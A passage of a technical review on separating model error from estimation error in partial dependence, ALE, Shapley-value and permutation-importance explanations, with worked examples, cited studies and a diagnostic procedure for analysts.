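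Variation between refits of one algorithm is model variance. Cavus and colleagues used the same rows but changed the algorithm or its settings, so much of the disagreement between their models may come from differences in model bias. More training data reduces model variance but need not remove this disagreement, because two algorithms can converge to different curves and still have errors within 5% of each other. Agreement would not guarantee that the curves are correct, because most of the models in the study were tree models, which could all share the bias that XGBoost showed with correlated features.

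Models with nearly identical predictions can also have different PD curves because a developer has deliberately manipulated one of them. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, used insurance and COMPAS data to show that a developer can alter a model so that its PD curves hide discrimination, while almost all of its predictions for real cases stay the same. A regulator who computed such a curve on a million rows would estimate it very precisely, but the curve would still be misleading.

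### Values that nobody observed

Both training and explanation require complete rows, so analysts often fill in missing values first, a step called imputation. Later calculations usually treat the filled-in values as observed, so the confidence bands leave out the uncertainty about the true values.

Multiple imputation is the usual remedy. The analyst fills in the data m times, with some randomness, and repeats the analysis on each version. If W is the average variance within the versions and B the variance of the results between them, the total variance is

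W + (1 + 1/m)·B.

Suppose W is 0.04 and B is 0.02. With 40 versions, the total variance is 0.0605. With a single version, it is 0.08, but the analyst cannot estimate B and reports only 0.04. A nominal 95% interval then covers the true value about 83% of the time.

Golchian and Wright tested how much this matters for explanations, including PD curves. They drew 1,000 rows from a linear or a non-linear process, deleted 10%, 20% or 40% of the values, and filled them in by four methods. Mean imputation, which inserts each feature's mean, and MissForest, which predicts missing values with random forests, each produced one completed data set. Two versions of multiple imputation produced 10 to 40 each. Golchian and Wright then refitted linear models and XGBoost up to 20 times on each completed data set, built bands from the refits, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times.

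Single imputation understated the variance, and its intervals covered their target too rarely. Coverage generally fell as the share of missing values rose. The problem was milder for PD curves than for importance scores, but their coverage was still poor. Multiple imputation generally gave wider intervals, and their coverage was usually closer to 95%. The imputed values caused little bias in the PD curves in these simulations, so they mainly affected the bands.

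The results were less reassuring when Golchian and Wright deleted 40% of the values at random from a real data set of 1,599 red wines and used XGBoost to predict quality ratings. With multiple imputation, the PD curve for alcohol stayed close to the curve from the complete data, with a wider band at most alcohol levels. Mean imputation distorted the curve for very weak and very strong wines, because it replaces extreme values with average ones. It also made the band narrower than the one from the complete data, so the analysis with less information appeared more precise.

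The good coverage of multiple imputation was partly luck. In some settings, coverage was higher than with complete data. Golchian and Wright attribute this to multiple imputation overstating the variance while bootstrap refits understated it, so that the two errors cancelled. They may not cancel in other settings. The coverage figures also leave out model bias, because the target was the algorithm's average curve on complete data.

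Why values are missing also matters. For PD curves of linear models, every method did considerably worse when the chance of a value being missing depended on the value itself, as when people with high incomes decline to state them. Collecting more rows the same way would not fix this, because people with high incomes would still decline.

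## Do Shapley values and permutation importance have the same two sources of error?

Shapley values and permutation importance, which analysts often show alongside feature-effect curves, both have model error and estimation error because they are computed from a fitted model and a finite sample. Shapley values divide a single prediction among the features. Computing them usually involves two kinds of sampling, which makes their estimation error more complicated. Permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy depends on each feature, and model error behaves differently here because the method compares predictions with outcomes.

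### Two summaries and their targets

Let v(S) be the average prediction when the features in a set S keep the values of the case being explained and all other features take the values of randomly drawn rows. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in v(S) from adding that feature to S, taken over all orders in which the features could be added. The Shapley values of all features add up to the case's prediction minus the average prediction. SHAP is the best-known family of methods for computing them.

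This is the marginal definition. A conditional definition takes the missing values only from cases that resemble the explained case in the features of S.

If S contains one feature, v(S) under the marginal definition is the PD at that case's feature value. With two features, the Shapley value of the first is

φ₁ = ½ · { PD(x₁) − average prediction } + ½ · { h(x₁, x₂) − PD(x₂) }.

Permutation importance is the increase in a model's error when someone shuffles a feature's column:

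PFI(h) = E[ L(Y, h(X̃, W)) ] − E[ L(Y, h(X, W)) ].

L is a loss such as the squared error, and X̃ is a value of the feature drawn independently of the rest of the row. As with PD, Molnar and colleagues define the true importance by replacing h with the true function f.

### The linear case

Suppose the fitted model is linear and a feature with standard deviation 1 has a coefficient of 2. Its Shapley value is then

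φ₁ = 2 · (x₁ − average of x₁).

The average is computed over the background sample, the rows that supply values for missing features. With 100 background rows, the average has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1, so the Shapley value has a standard deviation of 0.2. For a case one standard deviation above the mean, the correct Shapley value is 2, so the typical error is 10%. With 10,000 rows, it would be 1%.

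The error is the same for every case, like the vertical shift of an uncentred PD curve, so differences between cases are exact. The error still matters when an analyst explains a single prediction. A case with an average x₁ should receive zero, but a sample of 100 rows typically gives it 0.2 or −0.2.

The standard error formula for PD also applies to Shapley values. A Shapley value is the average of the values computed from each background row alone. Here, a row with value zᵢ gives 2·(x₁ − zᵢ). These values have a standard deviation of 2, and dividing by √100 gives a standard error of 0.2 again. This calculation works for any model if the analyst evaluates all feature subsets.

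An example in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) shows why the choice of background matters as well as its size. The model adds up four features, which equal 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the explained case. With a background of zeros, the Shapley values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. With 100 background rows drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, they are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. Most of the change is correct, because each feature has a population mean of 5 in the second background, which makes the correct values −4, −3, −2 and −1. The remaining differences, at most 0.34, are estimation error.

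Refitting the model adds another kind of variation, which more background rows do not reduce. If the coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.1 between refits, the Shapley value's standard deviation is 0.1 for a case one standard deviation from the feature's mean and 0.2 for a case two standard deviations away.

If the coefficient is right on average, so is the Shapley value. More generally, marginal Shapley values are weighted sums of average predictions, so an algorithm that is unbiased at every point gives unbiased Shapley values, for the same reason that it gives an unbiased PD curve. But averaging absolute Shapley values over many cases to rank the features introduces bias. Suppose a feature has no effect and its fitted coefficient varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its true importance is zero, but positive and negative coefficients both produce a positive estimate,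 which averages about 0.06 if the coefficient and the standardized feature are normally distributed.

### Sampling feature subsets

Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so software usually evaluates only some of them. KernelSHAP, a common method, fits a weighted linear regression to v(S) for randomly chosen subsets and uses the coefficients as estimates of the Shapley values.

*Shapley Values* (2025) notes that in the linear case, this sampling adds no error once the sampled subsets are varied enough to determine the coefficients. With interactions, the order in which features join the set matters. In the model x₁·x₂, where both features average zero, if x₁ = x₂ = 2, the contribution of x₁ is 0 if it joins first and 4 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 2. An estimate from one random order is either 2 too low or 2 too high, but averaging the results from an order and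 its reverse gives the exact value.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, used a similar method, evaluating each sampled subset together with its complement. On four data sets, ordinary KernelSHAP needed between 2.5 and 13.7 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy, about nine times on average. They also split KernelSHAP's error into bias and variance by explaining one income prediction 250 times. Almost all of the error was variance, which fell in inverse proportion to the number of sampled subsets. They used this rate to build confidence intervals and decide when to stop sampling.

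Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, took a Bayesian approach to the same uncertainty. Their method, BayesSHAP, gives a credible interval for each regression coefficient. With 100 altered inputs per explanation, nominal 95% intervals contained the value computed from 10,000 altered inputs in 88% to 98% of cases, depending on the data. The reference values came from the same fitted model, so this test did not cover variation between refits.

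Later work has improved the sampling. *PolySHAP* (2026) makes the estimates more accurate by adding interaction terms to the regression. It also explains why pairing subsets with their complements helps in general, not only in special cases. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, a sample size proportional to d·log⁴d is sufficient for KernelSHAP with d features, and one proportional to d·log²d is sufficient for LeverageSHAP, a newer variant. The number of subsets grows much faster, as 2ᵈ.

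Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, avoids evaluating any subset twice. If the method for calculating v(S) stays fixed, the estimated variance reaches zero once the analyst has evaluated every subset (1,024 for ten features). In the linear example, an interval based on this variance would then have zero width, even though the background sample would still cause a typical error of 0.2.

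### Background rows and retraining

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured the background error for a neural network that predicted deaths in intensive care. They drew 100 background samples of each size. When the size rose from 100 to 1,000 rows, the variance of the SHAP values for age, summed over patients, fell from 153 to 11. For 17 of the 21 variables, the variance fell by a factor of 7 to 16, close to the factor of ten that the 1/n rule predicts.

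Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, compared this variation with the effect of retraining. They kept the model fixed and redrew 100 background rows, then kept the explanation settings fixed and retrained the model with different random seeds. Retraining generally changed the SHAP values more on two data sets with fewer than 1,000 rows, while redrawing the background changed them more on two with about 45,000 rows.

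The error decomposition suggests that this happens because a larger training set usually makes the model more stable, while the number of background rows stays fixed at 100. The experiment probably understates model variance, because each retraining used the same training rows.

The variation was large enough to change which feature ranked as most important. For a neural network on one of the large data sets, on credit risk, the top-ranked feature for a case differed between two runs in 43% of comparisons. With ten features, the software could evaluate all 1,024 subsets, so the background rows are the likely cause. Selecting the rows by the kernel thinning method of Baniecki and colleagues reduced the figure to 32%.

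Using cluster centres as the background, instead of random rows, made Shapley values agree much more closely across repeated runs. On the same data, however, cluster centres gave values roughly three to eight times as far from those computed with the full training set as random rows did. In the terms used for curves, clustering reduced estimation variance but increased estimation bias.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a similar comparison for SHAP rankings. The order of 37% of feature pairs was unstable when both the model and the test rows changed, and the order of 23% was unstable when the test rows stayed fixed. The paper therefore attributes about 63% of the instability to the models. But the first experiment also changed the training rows, so some of the remaining instability may come from the models too.

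Intervals that account for more than subset-sampling error are still new. *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (2025) computes Shapley values from Bayesian models, with credible intervals that reflect uncertainty about the fitted function. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) gives large-sample confidence intervals for the average size of Shapley values in the data-generating process. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) found that shapr and xplainfi, two packages that compute conditional Shapley importances, provide no intervals with established coverage. The conditional definition is harder because the analyst must also estimate, for every subset, how the missing features depend on the known ones.

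### Why permutation importance needs new rows

In simulations by Heiß and colleagues, computing a PD curve on training rows does little harm. Permutation importance is different because its formula includes the outcome, and a model fits outcomes more closely in its training rows than in new rows.

Suppose a model has one feature and predicts the outcome of the nearest training row, and the outcome is pure noise with variance 1, so the feature's true importance is zero. On the training rows, the model's squared error is zero because each row is its own nearest neighbour. After shuffling, the prediction for each row is another row's outcome, and the average squared error rises to about 2, which makes the estimated importance about 2. On new rows, the error is about 2 both before and after shuffling, so the estimated importance is close to zero. The model's PD curve is the same for any explanation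 rows, because there are no other features to average over.

Permutation importance also has estimation error in cases where a centred PD curve has none. Suppose the outcome is 2·x₁ plus noise, where x₁ and the noise are standard normal, and the fitted model is exactly right. The importance of x₁ under squared error is 8. With 100 test rows and one random replacement value per row, its standard error is 1.26. Averaging over many replacement values per row can reduce the standard error only to 0.69, because the test rows and their noisy outcomes are still a finite sample.

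### An unbiased learner with biased importance

For a new row, the expected squared error of an unbiased algorithm is the squared error of f plus the variance of the prediction between refits. This holds both before and after shuffling. The average importance over refits is therefore

true importance + average variance at shuffled inputs − average variance at real inputs.

The two variances differ if shuffling creates unusual combinations of feature values, because predictions for these combinations usually vary more between refits. Suppose the outcome depends linearly on x₂ but not on x₁, the two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the noise has variance 1. An ordinary linear regression is unbiased here, so its average coefficient for x₁ is zero. But with 100 training rows, the average permutation importance of x₁ is about 0.085 instead of zero, and with 1,000 rows it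 is about 0.0085.

PD avoids this problem because it averages predictions, so refits that predict too high cancel out those that predict too low. Squared errors do not cancel this way.

Molnar and colleagues prove that unbiasedness does carry over if the analyst uses squared error and draws the replacement values from the feature's distribution conditional on the rest of the row. The altered rows then have the same distribution as the real ones, and the two variances cancel. But conditional importance is a different target. It measures what a feature adds to the information in the others, so two near-copies of the same feature can both score close to zero.

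### Coverage of importance intervals

Molnar and colleagues tested confidence intervals for importance in the same simulations as their PD bands, with 15 refits and the same variance correction. For linear models trained on 1,000 rows from the linear process, nominal 95% intervals had coverage of 0.25 with an uncorrected bootstrap, 0.68 with the correction, and 0.95 with new data for each refit. Both bootstrap figures are well below those for PD. Importance intervals did better for random forests and single trees, with coverage of 0.42 before correction and 0.90 after.

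The low coverage for linear models implies that importances from different refits were strongly correlated. If errors were normal, a correlation of about 0.74 would give coverage of 0.25 without the correction and 0.67 with it, almost exactly the reported figures. The correction assumes a correlation only half as high.

A likely reason is that every row's outcome can affect the importance in every refit. Outcomes in the training part affect the coefficient, and outcomes in the held-out part affect the measured loss. A chance association between a feature and the outcome in the full data set therefore raises the feature's importance however the analyst splits the rows. Outcomes affect PD only through the training part.

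These intervals are designed to cover the algorithm's average importance, so even with coverage of 0.95 they would not account for the bias of 0.085 in the example above. Golchian and Wright applied the same procedure to average absolute SHAP values, and uncorrected intervals generally had poor coverage there too, before accounting for missing data.

An alternative is to design the model so that new rows are unnecessary. Cheng and Zheng (2026), in *LOCO-AdaMP*, train many small models on random subsets of rows and features and average their predictions. They measure a feature's importance by comparing the error of the small models that lack the feature with the error of the whole collection. For each row, they use only small models that did not train on it, which removes the memorisation problem without setting data aside. They prove that the resulting confidence intervals have the right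 coverage in large samples. But the intervals are for a feature's importance to that fitted collection of models, not to the data-generating process, and an analyst cannot apply the method to a model that someone else has trained.

### Calibration on altered inputs

All these methods query the model on altered inputs. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, studied the calibration of predicted probabilities on such inputs. When a calibrated classifier gives a set of cases a probability of 80%, the outcome occurs in 80% of them.

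They replaced features in tabular data with their averages and blanked out or blurred parts of images, then measured the calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. For a simple neural network on credit data, the largest error at any level of alteration was 0.48. The usual remedy, temperature scaling, adjusts a model's confidence by a single factor chosen on unaltered inputs, and it raised this maximum to 0.60. Their method, ReCalX, chooses a separate factor for each share of altered features and reduced it to 0.05.

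Decker and colleagues prove that calibration error directly lowers the measured value of a set of features when importance is measured by cross-entropy, a common loss for classifiers. In a test on electricity data, they removed the three features ranked most important and retrained the network. Its loss rose by 33% when they chose the features with ReCalX and by 24% when they used the original model, so the recalibrated ranking better identified features that mattered.

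The evidence for explanations of single predictions is weaker. A second theorem limits how far miscalibration can move such an explanation, but at 95% confidence the limit on the mean squared difference is at least 4.9. This is uninformative, because two sets of Shapley values for a probability can never differ by more than 4 on this measure. Experiments provide better support. With ReCalX, explanations of image classifiers changed less when the researchers altered the images slightly, although greater stability does not prove greater accuracy.

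For a scientist, miscalibration on altered inputs is a form of model error, like the extrapolation that Hooker and Mentch found in PD plots, and a larger background sample does not reduce it. An auditor should be more cautious about correcting it with ReCalX, because ReCalX changes the probabilities that enter the explanation, so the result no longer exactly describes the model in use.

Decker and colleagues did not test PD. On their tabular data, calibration error tended to grow with the share of altered features, so PD, which alters one feature at a time, may be less affected by this error than Shapley values are.

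### What carries over from the curves

The table compares the main results for PD with their counterparts, using the marginal definition of Shapley values.

| Result for PD | Shapley value of one prediction | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| Total error is model error plus estimation error | Holds | Holds |
| An unbiased algorithm gives an unbiased result | Holds | Needs squared error and conditional replacement values |
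| Estimation variance falls as 1/n | Holds for background rows; subset sampling adds its own variance | Holds for test rows |
| Without interactions, centring removes estimation error | Holds only for differences between cases | Fails |
| Training rows cause negligible bias in simulations | Not established; Heiß and colleagues cite evidence of bias for SHAP | Fails |

Less of the ALE analysis carries over. Shapley values and permutation importance do not divide a feature into intervals, so they have no empty intervals or errors that accumulate along a curve. Their conditional versions are the closest parallel to ALE, because they also avoid unrealistic inputs by relying on cases with similar feature values, which leaves fewer cases to estimate from than the full sample.

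## How does separating the errors change what a reader should conclude or do?

Whether an error in a curve matters depends on what the reader wants to use the curve for. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict heart disease, and a plot shows how the predicted risk changes with age. An auditor, a developer and a scientist may all look at this plot, and an error that is serious for one can be irrelevant to another.

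### Three readers of one curve

**The auditor** checks the model that the hospital is using now, with an attitude that Freiesleben and colleagues describe as sceptical. She holds the model to a standard, for example that predicted risk should not fall as patients get older. If predicted risk does fall, the model fails the check, even if risk also falls with age among real patients. She may also want to know how the model treats unrealistic combinations of values, since a typing error could produce one. Only estimation error concerns her. Refitting would tell her about models that the hospital does not use.

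The developer retrains the model every year. The hospital may have approved this year's curve, but next year's model will have a different one, so he also needs to know how much the curve changes between refits. A bias that all the refits share does not affect the size of that change. His refits should repeat every step that could turn out differently next year, including tuning the settings and filling in missing values. If he only resamples this year's records, he will miss any change in the kind of patients who come to the hospital.

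**The scientist** wants to learn about heart disease. Freiesleben and colleagues call her attitude trusting because she hopes to learn something new from the model, but they add that she should first audit and improve it several times. Estimation error, variation between refits and bias all matter to her. Recomputing the curve can reveal estimation error and variation between refits. To assess bias, she needs other evidence, such as the model's accuracy on new patients and how the study recruited its participants.

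In the school grades example, a researcher averaged her neural network's predictions of mathematics grades among students with similar Portuguese grades and drew two bands around the resulting curve. One included only estimation error, and the other also included variation between refits. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude from the two plots that most of the uncertainty came from the model. On a scale from 0 to 20, the researcher could be confident about the relationship for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, but outside this range the true value might be far from the curve. An auditor would need only the first band, but a scientist needs the second. Even the second band is valid for the true effect only if the algorithm is unbiased, which Freiesleben and colleagues call a strong and untestable assumption.

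### The bump in the heart-disease curve

Molnar and colleagues built their main example around a scientist of this kind. She has a public data set of 918 patients and wants to know how heart disease is associated with medical and social characteristics. She compares three algorithms by five-fold cross-validation. The random forest predicts slightly better than logistic regression. A single decision tree has a Brier score of 0.258, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by predicting a 50% risk for every patient, so it is useless for her purpose. She chooses the forest, trains it on 60% of the patients and keeps the other 40% for testing.

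To avoid unrealistic patients, the researcher uses the variant of PD that averages over the other features as they occur at each age. This requires a second random forest, which generates plausible values of the other features for a given age. The curve rises with age and has a small bump, at around 55 according to the paper's introduction and around 50 according to its results section. She finds the curve plausible but does not know whether its shape reflects the patients or the calculation.

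Molnar and colleagues then drew the curve with two bands. For the first, they kept the forest fixed, so the band included only the error from averaging over a finite sample. For the second, they used the 15 refits described earlier and averaged their curves. Both curves rise with age, with a strong increase around 55, but the refit band is wider. The bump is smoother in the average curve, and Molnar and colleagues attribute it partly to uncertainty in fitting the model. They conclude that a researcher who ignored this uncertainty would be overconfident about the curve. They also warn that the fixed-model band narrows as the explanation sample grows, which can create a "false sense of confidence".

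An auditor can treat a bump that stands out clearly from the fixed-model band as a property of the forest in use, and may want to ask why patients of that age get higher predictions than slightly younger or older patients. A developer should expect the bump to shrink or move after retraining. A scientist has much better support for the general rise with age than for the bump.

Averaging smooths the small steps in any forest's predictions, so a smoother average does not prove that the bump was noise. But a bump that appeared in every refit could still be a peculiarity of these 918 patients, because all the refits used the same data. Both bands also leave out errors in the second forest, as Molnar and colleagues acknowledge. An analyst can generate any number of patients from that forest, so the fixed-model band can become extremely narrow even if those patients are unrealistic. Logistic regression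 predicted almost as well, so checking whether its curve also has a bump would be an easy additional test.

Refitting also changed the feature ranking. Cholesterol ranked second in importance in the single forest, but in the average over refits, sex and a measurement from an exercise test came directly after the top two. Only the type of chest pain and the slope of one segment of the electrocardiogram had intervals that excluded zero in either analysis.

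A similar curve in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* shows why the remedy for an error depends on its source. The chapter uses a random forest trained on 80% of a data set of 270 patients and computes the PD curve for age on the remaining 54. The predicted risk falls from age 30 to 43, although younger people should have a lower risk. The chapter gives two likely reasons: the data include few patients under 40, and the young people in this study had heart disease more often than young people in general.

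Neither reason involves estimation error. PD averages over all 54 explanation rows at every age, so having few young patients does not in itself make the average less precise at 35. But it left the forest little data to learn from at that age, and the remedy is to train on more young patients. Because of the unusual disease rate, even a perfect model of this study's population would show the fall. The curve would be correct for that population but wrong for the public, and only a study that recruits differently can correct this.

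### A procedure for telling the errors apart

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) demonstrates how to separate the two kinds of variation with a small example. The outcome is the sum of nine features plus noise, and a tenth feature, X₁, has no effect. The first plot shows the PD curve for X₁ from a random forest trained on 100 rows. The second shows ten curves from the same forest, each computed on a new sample of 100 rows. The third shows ten curves from ten new forests, each trained on a new sample. A reader who saw only the first plot could mistake random variation for an effect of X₁.

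An analyst can turn this demonstration into a procedure for real data:

1. **Name the target.** Decide whether the curve should describe one model, an algorithm or the world.
2. **Make the curves comparable.** Use the same grid for all of them, the same intervals for ALE, and the same method of centring.
3. **Recompute the curve with the model fixed.** Use ten or more new explanation samples of the same size as the original. If there are no new rows, bootstrap a held-out set. For PD, the standard-error formula gives the same information directly.
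4. **Refit the model.** Train ten or more models on new or bootstrapped training data, and compute all their curves on one held-out set of explanation rows, so that only the models differ.
5. **Compare the two spreads** at the feature values that matter for the conclusion.
6. **Check predictive accuracy and feature dependence.** Compare the model's error on new cases with that of simpler models, and find out whether the curve relies on combinations of values that hardly occur.

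Step 2 is easy to neglect. In the demonstration, the mean outcome varies between training samples with a standard deviation of about 0.13. A forest's average prediction stays close to the mean of its training sample, so uncentred curves from different forests would shift up or down by about 0.13 even if they all had the same shape.

In step 5, the analyst should measure the quantity the conclusion is about. A bump at 55 is a difference between neighbouring parts of the curve, so for each refit the analyst can subtract the average of the values at 50 and 60 from the value at 55 and count how often the result is positive. This is more informative than a band around the value at 55, because refits may differ in the level of risk but show the same bump, or the reverse.

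Comparing the two standard deviations gives only an approximate answer. With ten curves of each kind and normally distributed errors, one standard deviation has to be about twice the other before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A large difference is still useful for deciding what to do next. Suppose a PD curve has a standard deviation of 0.01 across explanation samples and 0.03 across refits. The combined standard deviation is √(0.01² + 0.03²) = 0.032, and using ten times as many explanation rows would reduce it only to 0.030. For an ALE curve with standard deviations of 0.05 across explanation samples and 0.02 across refits, the same increase in rows would reduce the combined value from 0.054 to about 0.025.

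The accuracy check in step 6 has limits. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a high error does not always mean a bad model, because the features may contain little information about the outcome. Measured accuracy is also unstable in small data sets. When *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* tests tuned boosted trees on the heart-disease data by ten-fold cross-validation, accuracy in the first four folds ranges from 67% to 100%.

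| Finding | Likely source | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Curves shift vertically but keep their shape | Overall level of predictions | Centre the curves |
| Shapes vary with the model fixed | Estimation variance | Use more explanation rows; for ALE, also try fewer intervals |
| Shapes vary between refits | Model variance | Train on more data or use a more stable algorithm; average the refits unless the target is one model |
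| Both spreads are small, but simpler models predict better | Possible model bias | Change the algorithm, settings or features |
| Both spreads are small, but features are strongly dependent | Possible bias at rare combinations | Limit the plotted range, or use ALE if it answers the question |
| Equally accurate algorithms give different curves | Differences in model bias | Show all the curves and claim only what they agree on |

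Some remedies reduce one error but can increase another. Stronger smoothing makes refits more alike but can flatten a real effect, and using fewer ALE intervals reduces variance but can add bias. An auditor should also ignore any remedy that changes the model, because she would then be describing a different model.

### What the procedure cannot detect

A curve can be wrong even when both spreads are small and the test error is low. All the refits may share a bias that hardly affects the test error, and if the study recruited unusual people, testing on patients from the same study will not reveal it.

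The procedure also doesn't protect against false findings from searching through many plots. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* gives the example of testing 50 unimportant features at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 92%. The same problem arises when an analyst looks at 50 curves and then tests the most striking bump. Ideally, the analyst should test that bump on data not used to find it.

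Stable curves are also not enough to support a causal conclusion. In the school example, the scientist may want to know whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve grades in mathematics. A thousand refits could show the same association between the two grades without answering this. Freiesleben and colleagues note that PD does give a causal effect if the model predicts the expected outcome perfectly and the other features meet the backdoor criterion. Roughly, these features must account for all common causes of the feature of interest and the outcome, and the feature of interest must not influence any of the others. The data alone usually cannot confirm that the criterion is met.

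### Does a large data set make estimation error negligible?

With a million rows, the estimation error of a PD curve is often too small to matter. In Heiß and colleagues' experiment on a known function, that many rows would give a typical error of about 0.001 on a curve that spans 7 units. An analyst who actually averages over a million representative rows can skip step 3 of the procedure. The case for ignoring estimation error is weaker in four common situations.

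**The software may not use all the rows in the data set.** Explanations require many predictions, so computing time often limits how many rows are used. Baniecki and colleagues needed 30 minutes to compute Shapley values for about 9,000 cases with 128 background rows. Using the full validation set as background would have taken about 60 times as long, or more than a day. The estimation error then depends on the 128 rows, however large the data set is.

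**ALE can need many more rows than PD.** For the single-jump model discussed earlier, the variance of the curve is 1/n for PD and K/n for ALE with K intervals. With 100 intervals, ALE needs a million rows to be as precise as PD with 10,000, but it needs far fewer when the model is smooth.

ALE estimates can be imprecise at rare feature values. Even in a data set of 100,000 people, an ALE interval for very high incomes may contain only five. If the change in prediction across that interval has a standard deviation of 1, the average change has a standard error of about 0.45. This error mainly affects the high-income end of the curve. If the rare values are at the low end, the error initially shifts all later points, but centring the curve over the data moves most of the error back to the low end. PD does not lose precision in this way, although the model's predictions may be poor at rare values.

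**The question may concern a small subgroup.** If one person in 10,000 has a certain disease, a million records include only about 100 people with it. A PD curve for this group averages 100 predictions at each point, so it is only as precise as one from a small study.

Even where the objection holds, it applies to only one of the two errors. More training data usually makes refitted models more alike, but it need not remove bias. When Heiß and colleagues trained tuned XGBoost models on 10,000 rows with two strongly correlated features, the PD curve for one of these features, X₁, still had a typical bias of about 0.41. With a large data set, an analyst should therefore spend less effort on estimating the average precisely and more on checking whether the model is right.

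### What applied studies report

In 2023, Molnar and colleagues cited applied articles with bands around PD curves, on subjects including volunteer work, fish stocks and air quality. These bands either included only estimation error or included variation between refits without correcting for the overlap in the refits' data.

Some recent medical studies report uncertainty for other results but not for their feature-effect curves. *Correlates of muscle strengthening exercise in adolescents* gives bootstrap confidence intervals for the model's accuracy, but its description of the PD plots mentions none. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* reports bootstrap intervals for SHAP importance but mentions none for the PD and ALE plots it uses to show the direction and approximate size of effects. These two examples do not show how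 common the practice is.

*Screening Signals of Reference-Defined Metabolic Syndrome Using HbA1c and LDL Cholesterol* is more explicit about its target. The study resampled patients to check whether the ranking of its two features was stable, and interpreted the SHAP values as a description of the fitted model, without drawing causal conclusions. Such a check suits an auditor, but if the model stays fixed during the resampling, the check does not show whether a retrained model would give the same ranking.

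Many studies report no explanation of their model, so they have no explanation errors to separate. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review, found that only 16 of 169 studies reported a method for explaining or interpreting their model. The review adds that using such a method did not in itself establish that the explanations were stable or clinically useful.

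Recent guidance does not always separate the two errors either. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* recommends confirming that SHAP results are robust by using other explanation methods, such as permutation importance. This can expose a weakness in one method, but all the methods describe the same fitted model. If a forest has learned a false bump at 55, several methods may reproduce it, and their agreement would give no information about whether the bump would reappear after a refit.

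Authors could prevent much of this confusion with a longer caption. The caption of a PD or ALE plot should state the target, the number of explanation rows, whether the model was trained on those rows, and what was varied to construct the band. One such caption might read, "Centred PD of one random forest, computed on 367 held-out patients; the band shows estimation error only." Readers would then know that the band does not show how much the curve might change if the forest were retrained.
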